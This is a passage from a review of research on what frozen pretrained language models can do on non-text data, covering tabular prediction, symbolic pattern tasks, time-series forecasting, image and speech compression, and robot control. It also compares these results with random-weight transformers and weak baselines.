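Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, studied a much stronger frozen model, Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it each table's whole training set in one prompt, with no tools. (With tools, a model could just write a program that runs XGBoost, which would say little about its own weights.)

To detect memorisation, Garnelo and Czarnecki removed every row of one class from the examples and then asked about rows of that class. A method that learns only from the examples can never name the missing class, but Claude named it almost every time on the iris and breast cancer tables. The main tests used 11 of the 19 tables.

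They then checked several common explanations for poor results on tables:

| Explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The classes overlap | Move them apart until they separate fully | Claude improves only slightly |
| The model can't follow columns in text | Add the answer as an extra column | Claude finds and copies it among up to 60 others |
| Long decimals confuse it | Round the numbers | No change |
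| Too many questions at once | Split the questions over several prompts | No change |
| Too many columns | Compress each table to fewer columns | Claude does better with fewer |

The result on decimals is a little surprising, because *TabGemma* (2025) names how software splits decimals into tokens as one of two main obstacles for language models on tables. The other is the limited length of the prompt.

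For the last test, they replaced the original columns with random weighted sums of them:

z = x · R

Here x is the original row, R is a matrix of random numbers, and z is the new row, which has between one column and the original number. More columns preserve more of the original information, so accuracy should rise or stay level, as it did for all eight standard methods. Claude's accuracy fell, and with 16 columns or more it was usually no better than always giving the most common answer. The same happened when simple two-column problems were spread over as many as 64 columns, although the underlying problem had not changed.

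With two columns, Claude's predictions agreed about 91% of the time with methods that copy the answers of nearby examples. With more columns, none of 252 versions of standard methods agreed with them more than 64.8% of the time. Bordt and colleagues had seen the same decline on artificial data, where GPT-4 matched logistic regression with two columns and fell behind as they added more.

The regression results fit this fairly well, since Claude 3 Opus did best with one to three inputs. Frozen language models can evidently do some computation on unfamiliar numbers, but they fail at table widths that a decades-old method handles easily. Garnelo and Czarnecki do not claim to know why.

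### TabPFN

TabPFN is a transformer that learns from examples in its input, as a prompted language model does, but has never trained on text. To make each synthetic training table, a program draws a random structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of some of the others plus noise, and generates rows from it. According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), TabPFN trained on about 130 million of these tables. In each, it was given the answers for some rows and had to predict the rest.

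This training teaches it to approximate

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) · p(φ | D) dφ

where D is the labelled rows, x the new row, y its answer and φ a process that might have generated the table. The formula averages the predictions of all such processes, weighted by how well each fits the labelled rows. Calculating the integral exactly is impractical, so the transformer learns to output the result directly. Given a real table, it predicts in a single pass with its weights fixed.

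According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the first version of TabPFN, from 2023, handled up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns, and version 2 raised this to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. In mid-2025, *ConTextTab* (2025) still described boosted trees as the leading method across benchmarks, with TabPFN ahead on tables of up to 10,000 rows. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the developers' report on the latest version, says it handles up to a million rows. It also reports that a slower variant beats every method outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 Elo points on the TabArena benchmark, which means winning about three comparisons in four. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several competitors, including TabICL and TabFM, also train only on synthetic tables.

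So the best general-purpose predictors for numerical tables need no language. Claude's failure can't be a general limit of frozen transformers, because TabPFN's weights are also fixed when it is given a new table, and it handles hundreds of columns. Training on text apparently doesn't teach this skill well. The architecture alone doesn't provide it either, because TabPFN had to be trained on millions of synthetic tables that its designers made to resemble real ones. Later versions also have separate attention layers for rows and columns, which language models lack.

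Language still helps when labelled rows are scarce or cells contain text, and developers have started to add it to table models. *ConTextTab* gives a network built for tables an embedding of each column's name, so the network can use the name's meaning without a language model having to process the numbers.

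## Numbers and symbols given as text, with no training

Claude and GPT-4 received their tables as plain text, with no training for the task. Researchers have tested models the same way on puzzles, forecasts, pictures and sound. This is the strictest test of a frozen language model because it uses no trained interface. Any skill the model shows must come from its earlier training rather than its architecture alone, because a random network with no trained parts only produces random tokens.

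The scores can still be too low or too high. Tokenisers often split numbers unevenly. GPT-3's turns 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and changing one digit can change the whole split. A model may then fail at a pattern that it could continue if it received the digits one by one. Scores can be too high if researchers try many prompt formats and report the best, or if the training text contains the test or something close to it.

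### Pattern machines

Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, gave language models prompts of this kind:

4 1 7, 1 4; 8 2 5, 2 8; 6 0 3, 0 6; 7 9 2,

The right continuation is 9 7, because each answer swaps the first two symbols and drops the third. Harder problems of this kind came from a grammar that combines up to 31 operations, such as reversing, shifting and repeating, on sequences of up to 32 symbols. These problems were new, so the models can't have memorised them.

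The other test was ARC, a set of 800 puzzles on small coloured grids. Each puzzle has about three worked examples, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Mirchandani and colleagues wrote the grids out row by row as digits, so the models had to find vertical patterns in a one-dimensional sequence.

| Method | Grammar sequences, % correct | ARC puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
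| text-davinci-003 (GPT-3 family) | 75 | 85 |
| Same model, random tokens for digits | 58 | 44 |
| text-davinci-002 | 69 | 64 |
| text-davinci-001 | 60 | 11 |
| PaLM, from Google | 74 | 42 |
| GPT-4 | not reported | 77 |
| DreamCoder, given the grammar's own operations | 76 | not reported |
| DreamCoder, given general list operations | 56 | not reported |

DreamCoder searches for a short program that fits the examples. Its scores here are averages over the published results for each length and number of operations. The best language model did about as well as a program search that had been told which operations to look for, which is impressive for a system with no training on the task. In 6 of the 21 settings in the average, there are no operations, so the answer is a copy of the input. text-davinci-003 averages about 65% on the other 15. With 32 symbols and seven or more operations, it gets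 only 12% to 22%.

The ARC result is weaker. The language model solved 85 of 800 puzzles, about 11%, while a brute-force search over hand-written grid operations solved 130. Mirchandani and colleagues note that the model beats some program-synthesis systems, but one of those solved 57 puzzles out of only 160 attempted, a success rate more than three times the language model's.

In the most informative version, Mirchandani and colleagues replaced each digit with a token drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, so that "8 6 8 6" might become "falls +# falls +#". Across five such alphabets, text-davinci-003 kept about three quarters of its score on the grammar sequences and half on ARC. The remaining performance is good evidence of general computation, because the tokens' meanings don't help and the model is very unlikely to have seen such strings before.

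The cause of the remaining loss is less clear. The model may have memorised some ARC puzzles in digit form, but that can't explain the drop on the grammar sequences. Unusual tokens seem to reduce accuracy by themselves. Even when the task was only to copy a sequence, accuracy fell from 100% to between 83% and 93%.

Mirchandani and colleagues went further and gave an 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM random vectors in place of existing tokens. The vectors had the same mean and spread as the model's embeddings. The tasks were simple, such as answering "7" to "7, 8, 8" after examples like "1, 2, 2, 1". PaLM did about as well with these vectors as with real tokens, but worse when the vectors had twice the spread. This is a nearly pure case of reused computation, because the inputs correspond to no word. But the model only has to copy the item in the same position as in the examples.

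### A controller for CartPole

In CartPole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Mirchandani and colleagues had language models play it through the prompt alone, using the idea behind the Decision Transformer. The prompt lists earlier episodes with their total rewards, followed by a higher reward than any so far, and the model continues the sequence. Each action is a single token, 1 for left or 2 for right, and the pole's angle and velocity are given as numbers from 0 to 100.

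The first 100 episodes, each lasting at most 200 steps, used random actions. Over the next 100, the models on average kept the pole up for longer, and text-davinci-003 learned to rock the cart back and forth. So a frozen text model can improve at a control task using only a record of its own attempts.

CartPole is an easy task, though, because pushing the cart towards the side where the pole is falling works quite well, and a model could pick up that rule from a few good episodes. In a game of finding a goal on a 9 by 9 grid, text-davinci-003 consistently succeeded within 50 episodes, but smaller models sometimes just repeated mediocre routes from the prompt. Mirchandani and colleagues say that these abilities are not enough to replace specialised algorithms.

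### Forecasting with digits

The forecasters built on GPT-2 and Llama needed trained input and output layers. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, did without them. Their method, LLMTime, writes a series as digits and has GPT-3 or LLaMA-2 70B continue the text. With two decimal places, the readings 0.123, 1.23, 12.3 and 123.0 become

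1 2 , 1 2 3 , 1 2 3 0 , 1 2 3 0 0

The spaces make GPT-3's tokeniser treat each digit separately. LLaMA-2's tokeniser already does this, and adding spaces makes that model's forecasts worse. The decimal point is unnecessary because its position is fixed. LLMTime also rescales the series so that most readings are below 1, which saves tokens. It then samples about 20 continuations and uses their median as the forecast.

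To compare LLMTime with methods that predict a smooth distribution, Gruver and colleagues converted the probabilities of digit strings into densities:

log p(x) = log p_k + n · log B

Here p_k is the probability of the digit string whose interval contains x, n is the number of decimal places, and B is the base, normally 10. If GPT-3 assigns "1 2 3" a probability of 0.3, LLMTime spreads that probability evenly between 1.23 and 1.24, giving a density of 30.

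LLMTime had the lowest or second-lowest average error on each of three collections of time series when compared with ARIMA and several neural networks trained on the data. Its lead was larger on measures that score the whole predicted distribution. Gruver and colleagues used those measures on eight series, and LLMTime beat the baselines almost every time.

Only two of those eight series have more than about 300 readings. A neural network trained from scratch on so few points is a weak baseline, and Gruver and colleagues partly attribute LLMTime's good results to the series being short. On the collection with the longest series, LLMTime was the best method on some datasets and the worst on others.

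The forecasting also involved some fitting. For GPT-3, Gruver and colleagues tried 32 combinations of scaling and number of digits on each of the eight series and kept the one that best predicted the last part of the training data. They tuned the baselines too, so the comparison is fair, but some adaptation to the task took place outside the weights.

GPT-3 matched or beat the baselines on three series recorded after its training data ended: traffic in Istanbul, a Taiwanese share price and electricity use in Turkey. This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the main results, although three series with 30 test readings each can't show much about how good the forecasts are.

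### Simplicity and repetition

Gruver and colleagues think that LLMTime works because language models give higher probability to simple and repetitive continuations. Infinitely many rules fit any finite series, and the simple ones usually forecast best. To test this explanation, they generated a noisy series from x + cos(x) and used a separate program to find formulas of increasing complexity that fit its first part. GPT-3 gave the highest probability to continuations from formulas that balanced fit against complexity, not to those from the formula with the closest fit.

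Language models' tendency to repeat themselves, a nuisance in prose, helps them forecast seasonal data. To continue the series 4.2, 8.6, 1.0, 4.2, 8.6, the model only has to copy the 1.0, which takes no knowledge of arithmetic or time series. Continuing a linear trend takes one addition per step. GPT-3 had more trouble with series that combined several such patterns.

If this is right, the transferred computation is much like the one in the pattern puzzles, where the model finds an earlier stretch that resembles the current one and continues the current one the same way. Later results are mostly consistent with this. *Time Series Forecasting with LLMs* (2024) found that language models do best on series with clear trends and seasons, and have difficulty with series that have several periods. They are also more sensitive to the most recent readings than to earlier ones.

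Among versions of GPT-3, LLaMA and LLaMA-2 without chat training, forecasts improved with the model's score on a general knowledge test. By contrast, larger language models had brought no consistent benefit in the systems with trained layers. But GPT-4 forecast worse than GPT-3, and the chat versions of LLaMA-2 mostly did worse than the originals. Gruver and colleagues attribute these results to GPT-4's tokeniser, which can't easily be made to split numbers into digits, and to training on human feedback, which can make a model's probabilities less reliable.

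### Noise and wording

Real time series are noisy, and *Univariate to Multivariate* (2025) describes how language models perform on complex, noisy data as underexplored. The few results are not encouraging. *In-Context and Few-Shots Learning for Forecasting Time Series Data* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) summarises a comparison in which Cao and Wang ran LLMTime with a later model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. ARIMA had a lower squared error on every dataset, and LLMTime did poorly on noisy signals. On a well-known airline passenger series, LLMTime's error was 10,381 and ARIMA's was 2,442.

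That reverses the original ranking. The two studies used different language models and may have tuned ARIMA with different degrees of care, so it isn't clear which ranking is more accurate. Gopali and colleagues' own test used sensor readings from a water-treatment plant. TimesFM, the model pretrained on time series, had the lowest error, ahead of OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both prompted with numbers as text.

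Adding a little noise to the input can improve forecasts. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection* (2025) added small random amounts to LLMTime's inputs and tested nine language models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, on hourly data from an electrical transformer. At most noise levels, all nine improved, usually more when the noise was very small. As the noise increased, some models stayed stable and others fluctuated a lot. Random noise adds no information about the series, so part of the original error probably comes from how the models handle particular strings of digits.

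The wording matters even more. In *Time Series Forecasting with LLMs*, GPT-3.5's average error on the airline series was 61 with LLMTime's format and less than 4 when the numbers were rewritten in natural language. An error of about 1% on monthly passenger numbers is suspiciously low. The rewording may have helped the model recall the series, which appears in many textbooks, or it may have made the task easier for some other reason. Either way, results from a single prompt format are weak evidence of the limit of what a frozen model can forecast.

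### Compressing images and sound

Predictions of the next symbol can also be used to compress data. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used this to measure how well text models predict images and speech. They used arithmetic coding, which represents a message as one number between 0 and 1. At each step, it divides the current interval among the possible symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities, then keeps the part for the symbol that actually comes next.

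For example, the message AIXI uses an alphabet of A, I and X. If the model first gives A a probability of 0.45, the interval shrinks to 0–0.45. This interval is then divided among A, I and X, in that order. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the part for I runs from 0.09 to 0.36. Its width, 0.45 · 0.6 = 0.27, is the probability of the message so far. The next two symbols narrow the interval to 0.322–0.341. The binary digits 0101010 specify a range wholly inside this interval, so those seven bits are the compressed message.

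The receiver runs the same model, makes the same divisions and reads the symbols back. In general, the code takes about

−Σ log₂ p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

bits, so better predictions give a shorter code. This is the same quantity that a language model minimises in training. Delétang and colleagues compare the seven bits with the four bytes that AIXI takes up as ordinary text, but most of that saving comes from having only three letters. A plain code for three letters needs two bits each, or eight in total.

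Delétang and colleagues cut greyscale patches of 2,048 pixels from ImageNet photographs, writing each patch as one row, and cut LibriSpeech speech recordings into pieces of 2,048 bytes. Text models can't take arbitrary bytes, so they halved each value to turn it into one of 128 characters and stored the lost bit separately. Compressed sizes are given as percentages of the original, and each figure for a conventional program is the better of two results, one with the data whole and one with it in pieces.

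| Compressor | Images | Speech | Images, with the model's size counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 68.6 | 36.4 | 68.6 |
| LZMA2, a general-purpose program | 57.9 | 29.9 | 57.9 |
| PNG, made for images | 58.5 | 32.2 | 58.5 |
| FLAC, made for sound | 60.9 | 30.3 | 60.9 |
| 3.2-million-parameter transformer, trained on Wikipedia | 215.8 | 228.2 | 216.5 |
| Chinchilla 1B | 62.2 | 24.9 | 262.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,453.4 |
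| Chinchilla 70B | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,048.0 |

Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model trained on web text, books and code, compresses images and sound better than the formats made for them. (The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% and 16.4%, than its table does.) The transformer trained only on Wikipedia more than doubles the size of the files, so neither the architecture nor a modest amount of English is enough. As expected, none of the models could compress random data.

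Counting the model's size reverses the result. The receiver needs the weights to decode the data, and at two bytes each, Chinchilla's 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes. The test data is one gigabyte, so the total is about 140 times as large as the uncompressed file. By the figures in the table, Chinchilla would have to compress about 1.3 terabytes of such images before it took up less space than PNG.

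Counting its weights makes Chinchilla useless as a practical compressor, but this is weaker evidence about transfer. The weights are counted to prevent a program from winning by storing the test data inside itself. Chinchilla was not trained on these images, and Delétang and colleagues think it unlikely that many of them were in its training text in encoded form. The compressed size without the weights is therefore a fair measure of how well it predicts pixels.

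The skill may be fairly shallow. Neighbouring pixels have similar brightness and sound waves repeat, so a predictor that picks up such regularities as it goes can save a lot of space. Chinchilla's compression improves as it works through each piece, which is in-context learning. But when Delétang and colleagues gave it the left half of each row of a photograph and had it generate the rest, the result was incoherent, though less noisy than gzip's. PNG also dates from the 1990s, and newer lossless formats such as JPEG XL compress photographs considerably better. PAQ8, which combines the predictions of many simple models, would have been a more demanding baseline, but the paper only mentions it and leaves it out of the comparison.

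### A humanoid robot in 2026

Current models do much harder things without any change to their weights. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and loading a dishwasher. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

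Astra got full marks on the piano and abacus tasks, and on fitting a part onto a moving cart. All the models lacked some other skills. In 90 attempts across all the models, they put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack and no laundry in the washing machine.

The models acted by writing and running code. They did not predict joint angles one after another, as text-davinci-003 had predicted pushes in CartPole. Before the test, each model had five practice episodes per task. It could keep only the files it wrote, such as notes and programs, and each test episode started with a copy of those files in a new room with a different layout. The models therefore did learn, but what they learned was stored in the files. The code could also do precise calculations that would be difficult for the model alone.

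How a language model is connected to a robot greatly affects its performance. In its robotics tests, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. A score therefore depends on the whole system, and separating the model's contribution from the controller's would require testing the system with one of them removed.

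Astra, which outperformed the specialised robot software, is more than a text predictor, since it also takes in camera images. *Robot-Use Agents* points out that agents such as Claude evolved from language models but now work with other kinds of data too. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that OpenAI presented the first GPT-6 version of Astra as much better at operating computers, and that its demonstrations included 3D models of a house and a car transmission. Astra may therefore have learned about space and movement from pictures, 3D software or even data about robots. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much it learned from text, and there is no version of Astra trained only on text to compare it with.

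The result is still evidence of broad ability. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), general-purpose language models rank first and second on the company's index of robot control, ahead of every system designed for robots. But this evidence differs in kind from Chinchilla's compression of images or text-davinci-003's work with random tokens. Those models were much weaker, but they were trained on text, so their results can show what carries over from that training to other data.

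## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The experiments differ too much in design to be compared on a single score. But most allow the pretrained model to be compared with at least one of a model with random weights, the same system without its language model, or a well-tuned specialist. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the specialist figure for single-dataset forecasting. The other margins come from the original experiments and their re-tests. A minus sign means the pretrained model did worse.

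| Case | Frozen | Trained | Margin over random weights | Margin over removal | Margin over a tuned specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 on images and ListOps, re-test | Attention and feedforward layers | Interface | +0.5 to +10.5 points | Not run | −0.2 to −11.5 points |
| GPT-2 on protein folds | Attention and feedforward layers | Interface | +3.4 points | Not run | −13 points |
| LLaMA block in an image classifier | One block | Everything else | Not run | +0.3 points | Not run |
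| Text model in a face classifier | The text model | The rest of the classifier | +18.5 points, or +5 over shuffled weights | +13.6 points | Not run |
| Gemma-3 writing down speech | Speech encoder and language model | One linear layer, layer norms | Not run | Not possible | 0.6 points fewer errors |
| GPT-2 on control tasks (LaMo) | Original weights | LoRA matrices, input and output parts | +5 points | Not run | About level |
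| Forecasting, one dataset at a time | Most or all of the language model | Input and output parts, sometimes LoRA | Better in 14 of 16 comparisons (CALF) | Worse in 47 of 78 | 1% to 3% more error (GPT4TS and CALF) |
| Forecasting, 55 datasets at once | GPT-2 | Input and output parts | Better on 17 of 17 datasets | Better on 12 of 17 | Better on 5 of 7 than 2024 models |
| GPT-3 family on symbol sequences | Everything | Nothing | Uninformative | Not possible | −1 point |
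| Claude Opus 4.6 on tables | Everything | Nothing | Uninformative | Not possible | Far behind from 16 columns up |
| Chinchilla compressing images | Everything | Nothing | Uninformative | Not possible | Files 10 points smaller than PNG |

Points on different tests aren't equivalent, so the direction of each difference is more informative than its size. Pretrained weights beat random ones in every row where the comparison is meaningful. They rarely beat a specialist, and the specialists they did beat were weak competition: PNG is old, Whisper had not been trained on the kind of recordings in the test, and better forecasting models have appeared since 2024.

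Only the face classifier and the forecasters were tested both with random weights in the language model and with the language model removed. In single-dataset forecasting, the two tests support opposite conclusions about whether the language model helps, because a frozen random network makes the forecasts worse than no network at all. Beating random weights is therefore weak evidence that the language model is useful, at least in systems that can work without one.

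### What random transformers can do

According to the architecture explanation, much of a frozen model's score would survive without any pretraining. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, tested how far this goes. They froze two-layer transformers at random weights and trained only the embeddings and the output layer. One task was modular addition, which here means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 199. The others were finding the value that follows a given marker in a list of up to 30 pairs, adding 10-digit numbers written backwards, and checking whether up to 60 brackets balance. These are median accuracies over ten random starts, in per cent:

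| Task | Random, width 1,024 | Random, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 | Fully trained LSTM, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100 | 1.3 | 97.2 | 100 |
| List lookup | 100 | 7.5 | 12.0 | 99.5 |
| 10-digit addition | 100 | 26.6 | 67.5 | 53.0 |
| Balanced brackets | 100 | 87.3 | 100 | 100 |

In the lookup task, one attention head connected each value to its marker, and a head in the next layer connected the query to the right value. Fully trained language models use much the same two-step circuit to repeat earlier text, but here it appeared in attention layers that had never been trained.

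Zhong and Andreas's explanation is that a wide random network already computes many different functions in different directions of its internal space, and training the embeddings places the inputs in directions where it computes a useful one. This should work only if the computation needs few dimensions. To check, they had random transformers imitate smaller networks, and the error rose sharply as the smaller networks' width increased from 12 to 16 to 32.

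Tasks that require a lot of stored detail are much harder for random transformers. A random transformer trained to memorise arbitrary number triples stored 0.41 bits per trained weight, compared with 2.88 for a fully trained one. A random transformer with about 10 million trained weights could write mostly grammatical children's stories, but it predicted text only about as well as a fully trained network with 0.7 million.

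These embeddings were also less constrained than GPT-2's interface in the image experiments. An embedding table can give each of the 199 numbers any vector, and training arranged them in a circle, which is part of the solution to modular addition. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the output layer, accuracy fell to 0.4% on unseen sums and 18% on lookup. This is consistent with the GPT-2 depth test on ListOps, where random weights did much worse than pretrained ones once the input layer and layer norms were fixed.

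Training can also make networks with random weights perform well by rescaling their features. *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm* (Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, 2020) froze image networks at random weights and trained only their batch norms, which standardise each feature over a group of examples and then scale and shift it. Accuracy was surprisingly high, partly because training switched off about a third of the random features. GPT-2's layer norms have similar scale and shift weights, which may be why training them closed most of the gap between text-trained and random weights on images and proteins.

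Attention seems to matter most when the network has to compare distant items, although the evidence comes from LSTMs that nobody has tuned. Lu and colleagues ran their improved random LSTM, with position embeddings and residual connections, on all seven tasks. On XOR, ListOps and CIFAR-10 by pixel, it stayed at 50%, 17% and 11%, while the random transformer got 100%, 34% and 36%. On MNIST, the LSTM got 92.5% and the random transformer 91.7%. A linear classifier gets about the same from the raw pixels, so at that untuned learning rate neither frozen network was adding much.

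Even before training, a network favours some functions over others. Teney and Hartmann (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, gave untrained networks random weights and found that the resulting functions were far from evenly spread in complexity. Components such as layer norms, residual connections and ReLUs (which replace negative numbers with zero) bias networks towards simple functions, while other components can bias them towards complex ones. Transformers inherit these biases from their components. A preference for simple functions would help on many kinds of data, so it is a plausible source of the architecture prior.

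But the prior doesn't suit all tasks equally well. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let training reshape a transformer's two main non-linear functions, the softmax in attention and the activation function in the feedforward layers. They then fixed the new functions and trained networks from scratch. On addition and nested arithmetic, the altered transformers learned two to three times as fast as standard ones. But a design tuned for one algorithmic task often did worse than the standard design on another. On English and code, the gains were small but carried over better between datasets. Teney and colleagues conclude that standard transformers suit natural language best, code less well, and algorithmic tasks least.

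This is compatible with random transformers adding long numbers perfectly, because the two studies asked different questions. Zhong and Andreas asked whether a wide network can represent a solution, whereas Teney and colleagues asked how quickly and reliably training finds one. The architecture can represent many solutions that are hard to find by training, and pretraining could make them easier to find.

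### Pretraining on sequences without meaning

If text teaches general computation, other structured sequences might too. Bloem (2025) argues for this theoretically in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*. Bloem also passes random characters through neural networks with random weights, which produces sequences with some predictable structure, and trains a transformer to predict them.

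To see why this could help with real data, suppose each possible source c has a prior probability p(c) and gives a sequence x the probability p_c(x). A predictor that averages over all sources gives it

m(x) = Σ p(c) · p_c(x)

The sum can't be smaller than any one of its terms, so for every source

−log₂ m(x) ≤ −log₂ p_c(x) − log₂ p(c)

The left side is the number of bits the averaging predictor needs to encode x. It exceeds the number the true source would need by at most −log₂ p(c), however long the sequence is. For a source with a prior of one in a million, this limit is about 20 bits. However, real data may come from a source with a far smaller prior, and a transformer only approximates m.

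Bloem's transformer beat chance on six simple datasets with no further training, and improved with scale. It also beat a Markov model fitted to the preceding symbols on some of them but not others, even though better predictions were possible. The transformer learned in context without ever having seen text, so at least some general skill with sequences does not require language.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, tested whether such skills help with language. Their data come from 12 by 12 grids of cells, each in one of ten states. A small random network sets the rule for updating each cell's state based on its neighbourhood. Every sequence has a different rule, so a model can predict the next grid well only by working out the rule from the earlier grids. They trained language models on 164 million tokens of this data before normal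 training on text, code or mathematics.

The warm-up on automata lowered final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 4% to 6% in models of 1.6 and 3 billion parameters. It also helped more than a warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of English. All the models went on to train on billions of tokens of text, so an English warm-up mostly gave them more of the data they would see anyway, while the automata added something different. The comparison therefore doesn't show that models learn more from automata than from language. The share of grade-school mathematics problems solved within 32 attempts rose only slightly, from 36.6% to 37.9%.

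The warm-up also works for images. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, trained vision transformers to fill in missing symbols in bracket sequences, discarded the symbol embeddings and then trained on photographs as usual. Spending 1% of the training budget on brackets raised accuracy on ImageNet from 77.5% to 79.2%. With the warm-up, the network could match the original accuracy using 28% fewer images. They ran more controls on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes:

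| Starting point for image training | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 68.5 |
| Nested brackets | 72.0 |
| Brackets that can close in any order | 70.1 |
| A string followed by its exact copy | 66.4 |
| Nested brackets with the symbols shuffled | 67.2 |
| Nested brackets, then the weights shuffled | 69.5 |
| No warm-up, attention weights set by a formula | 70.7 |

The structure of the data clearly matters, since pretraining on copies or shuffled brackets is worse than no pretraining. But the formula in the last row, called mimetic initialisation, uses no data at all. It gives attention matrices the strong diagonal that trained transformers tend to have, and it provides almost two thirds of the benefit of pretraining on brackets here and 1.2 of the 1.7 points on ImageNet. GPT-2's Markov heads, which seem to explain part of its success on running and hopping tasks, also have a strong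 diagonal. Some of what text pretraining contributes may therefore be simple enough to write down as a formula.

*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a warm-up can teach something specific. Its warm-up data simulate a stack, a memory in which the last item in is the first out. The model reads a list of additions and removals, then predicts what is left. After training on text and fine-tuning, small language models with this warm-up scored up to 3.9 points higher on questions that take several steps than models without it. They improved on questions where each step depends on the one before, but not consistently on questions that compare separate facts.

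Replacing the stack with a queue, in which the first item in is the first out, removed the benefit and left the models worse off than with no warm-up. The input sequences were identical and the models predicted text about equally well, so a generally easier start to training can't explain the difference. Timing also mattered, since the same stack training gave no average benefit when it came after the text phase, even at the best of several learning rates. If the training simply added a skill, it should have helped at either point, unless the later training also damaged what the model had learned from text.

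Researchers don't agree on which layers store the useful part of what a model learns in the warm-up. Lee and colleagues found that attention layers carry most of the benefit. Jiang and colleagues found the same for pure code, but for English, keeping only the feedforward layers from the warm-up worked better. The studies use different artificial data and different model sizes, and either could explain the different results.

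This work supports the idea that skills with sequences can transfer between very different kinds of data, and it removes most of the reason to think language is special. But it is indirect evidence about frozen language models, because all of these experiments except Bloem's zero-shot test train every weight after the warm-up, and most go from artificial data to text rather than from text to something else. In the frozen GPT-2 experiments, pretraining on bit memory nearly matched pretraining on text on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. A much better test would be to pretrain a model on automata or brackets, freeze it, and give it the same interface as GPT-2.

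### Weak baselines as a pattern

Outside cross-modal transfer, too, pretrained models have looked better than they were. ORCA, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2023, adapts a pretrained transformer to new data in two stages. It first trains an input network, the embedder, to make the new data statistically resemble a familiar dataset, and then fine-tunes the whole system. Shen and colleagues credited the embedder training for ORCA's success.

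*What explains the success of cross-modal fine-tuning with ORCA?* (García-de-Herreros, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) re-tested six of the tasks. On the three with two-dimensional inputs, skipping the embedder training made no difference. The three with sequence inputs, which used the text model RoBERTa, needed some embedder training, but more could make the results worse. Training the embedder to imitate random vectors also worked as well as training it to imitate real text, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the new data have to look like language.

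Freezing RoBERTa made results much worse on all three sequence tasks, even when the embedder and output layer continued to train. García-de-Herreros and colleagues also varied how much text the model had seen. On satellite measurements, random weights did as well as pretraining on about 30 billion tokens. On a DNA task, smaller amounts of text made no clear difference, but the full 30 billion tokens did. On heart recordings, even a little text helped. Judged by the pretrained scores alone, all three would have looked like successful transfer.

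Xu and colleagues found a similar problem in models pretrained on the right kind of data. On more than 50 tasks, they compared large models for DNA, satellite images and time series with simple models trained only on the task. For DNA, they used standard convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the sequence, and automatically tuned the filters' width and spacing. These networks averaged 0.761 over 18 tasks, compared with 0.725 for the best pretrained DNA model. Much of this lead came from tasks about histone marks. An adapted text model had also done well on such tasks, but it was compared with DNABERT-2 and Nucleotide Transformer, which both scored below the convolutional networks here. Matching those two models is therefore only weak evidence of transfer from text.

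In forecasting, their baseline was linear autoregression, which predicts the next value as a weighted sum of earlier ones:

x_t = a + b_1 · x_(t−1) + … + b_n · x_(t−n)

An autoregression on up to 512 earlier values has at most 513 weights. Its average error was 0.551. Among the forecasters built on GPT-2, GPT4TS had an error of 0.555 and CALF 0.568, while S²IP-LLM did slightly better than autoregression, at 0.545. Autoregression is about a century old and had seemed obsolete because the usual automatic software uses only about five earlier values, which gave an error of 0.896. Fixing this required only allowing a longer history and running the model on a graphics processor.

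The satellite results are less one-sided: the best pretrained model scores 78.8% and the tuned network 77.9%. Some pretrained time-series models also beat autoregression by a small margin. With a fifth of the training data, only one or two pretrained models in each field beat the tuned baseline, although defenders of pretraining often say that it helps when data are scarce.

### Which cases fit which explanation

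Weak baselines best explain claims that a frozen language model matches or beats methods made for the task. They account for GPT-2's apparent tie with fully trained transformers, its lead over a protein model trained from scratch, most of the single-dataset forecasting results and much of TabuLa-8B's reported lead on tables. Weak baselines can't explain a pretrained model's lead over the same system with random weights, unless the random network was badly tuned, as it was on MNIST.

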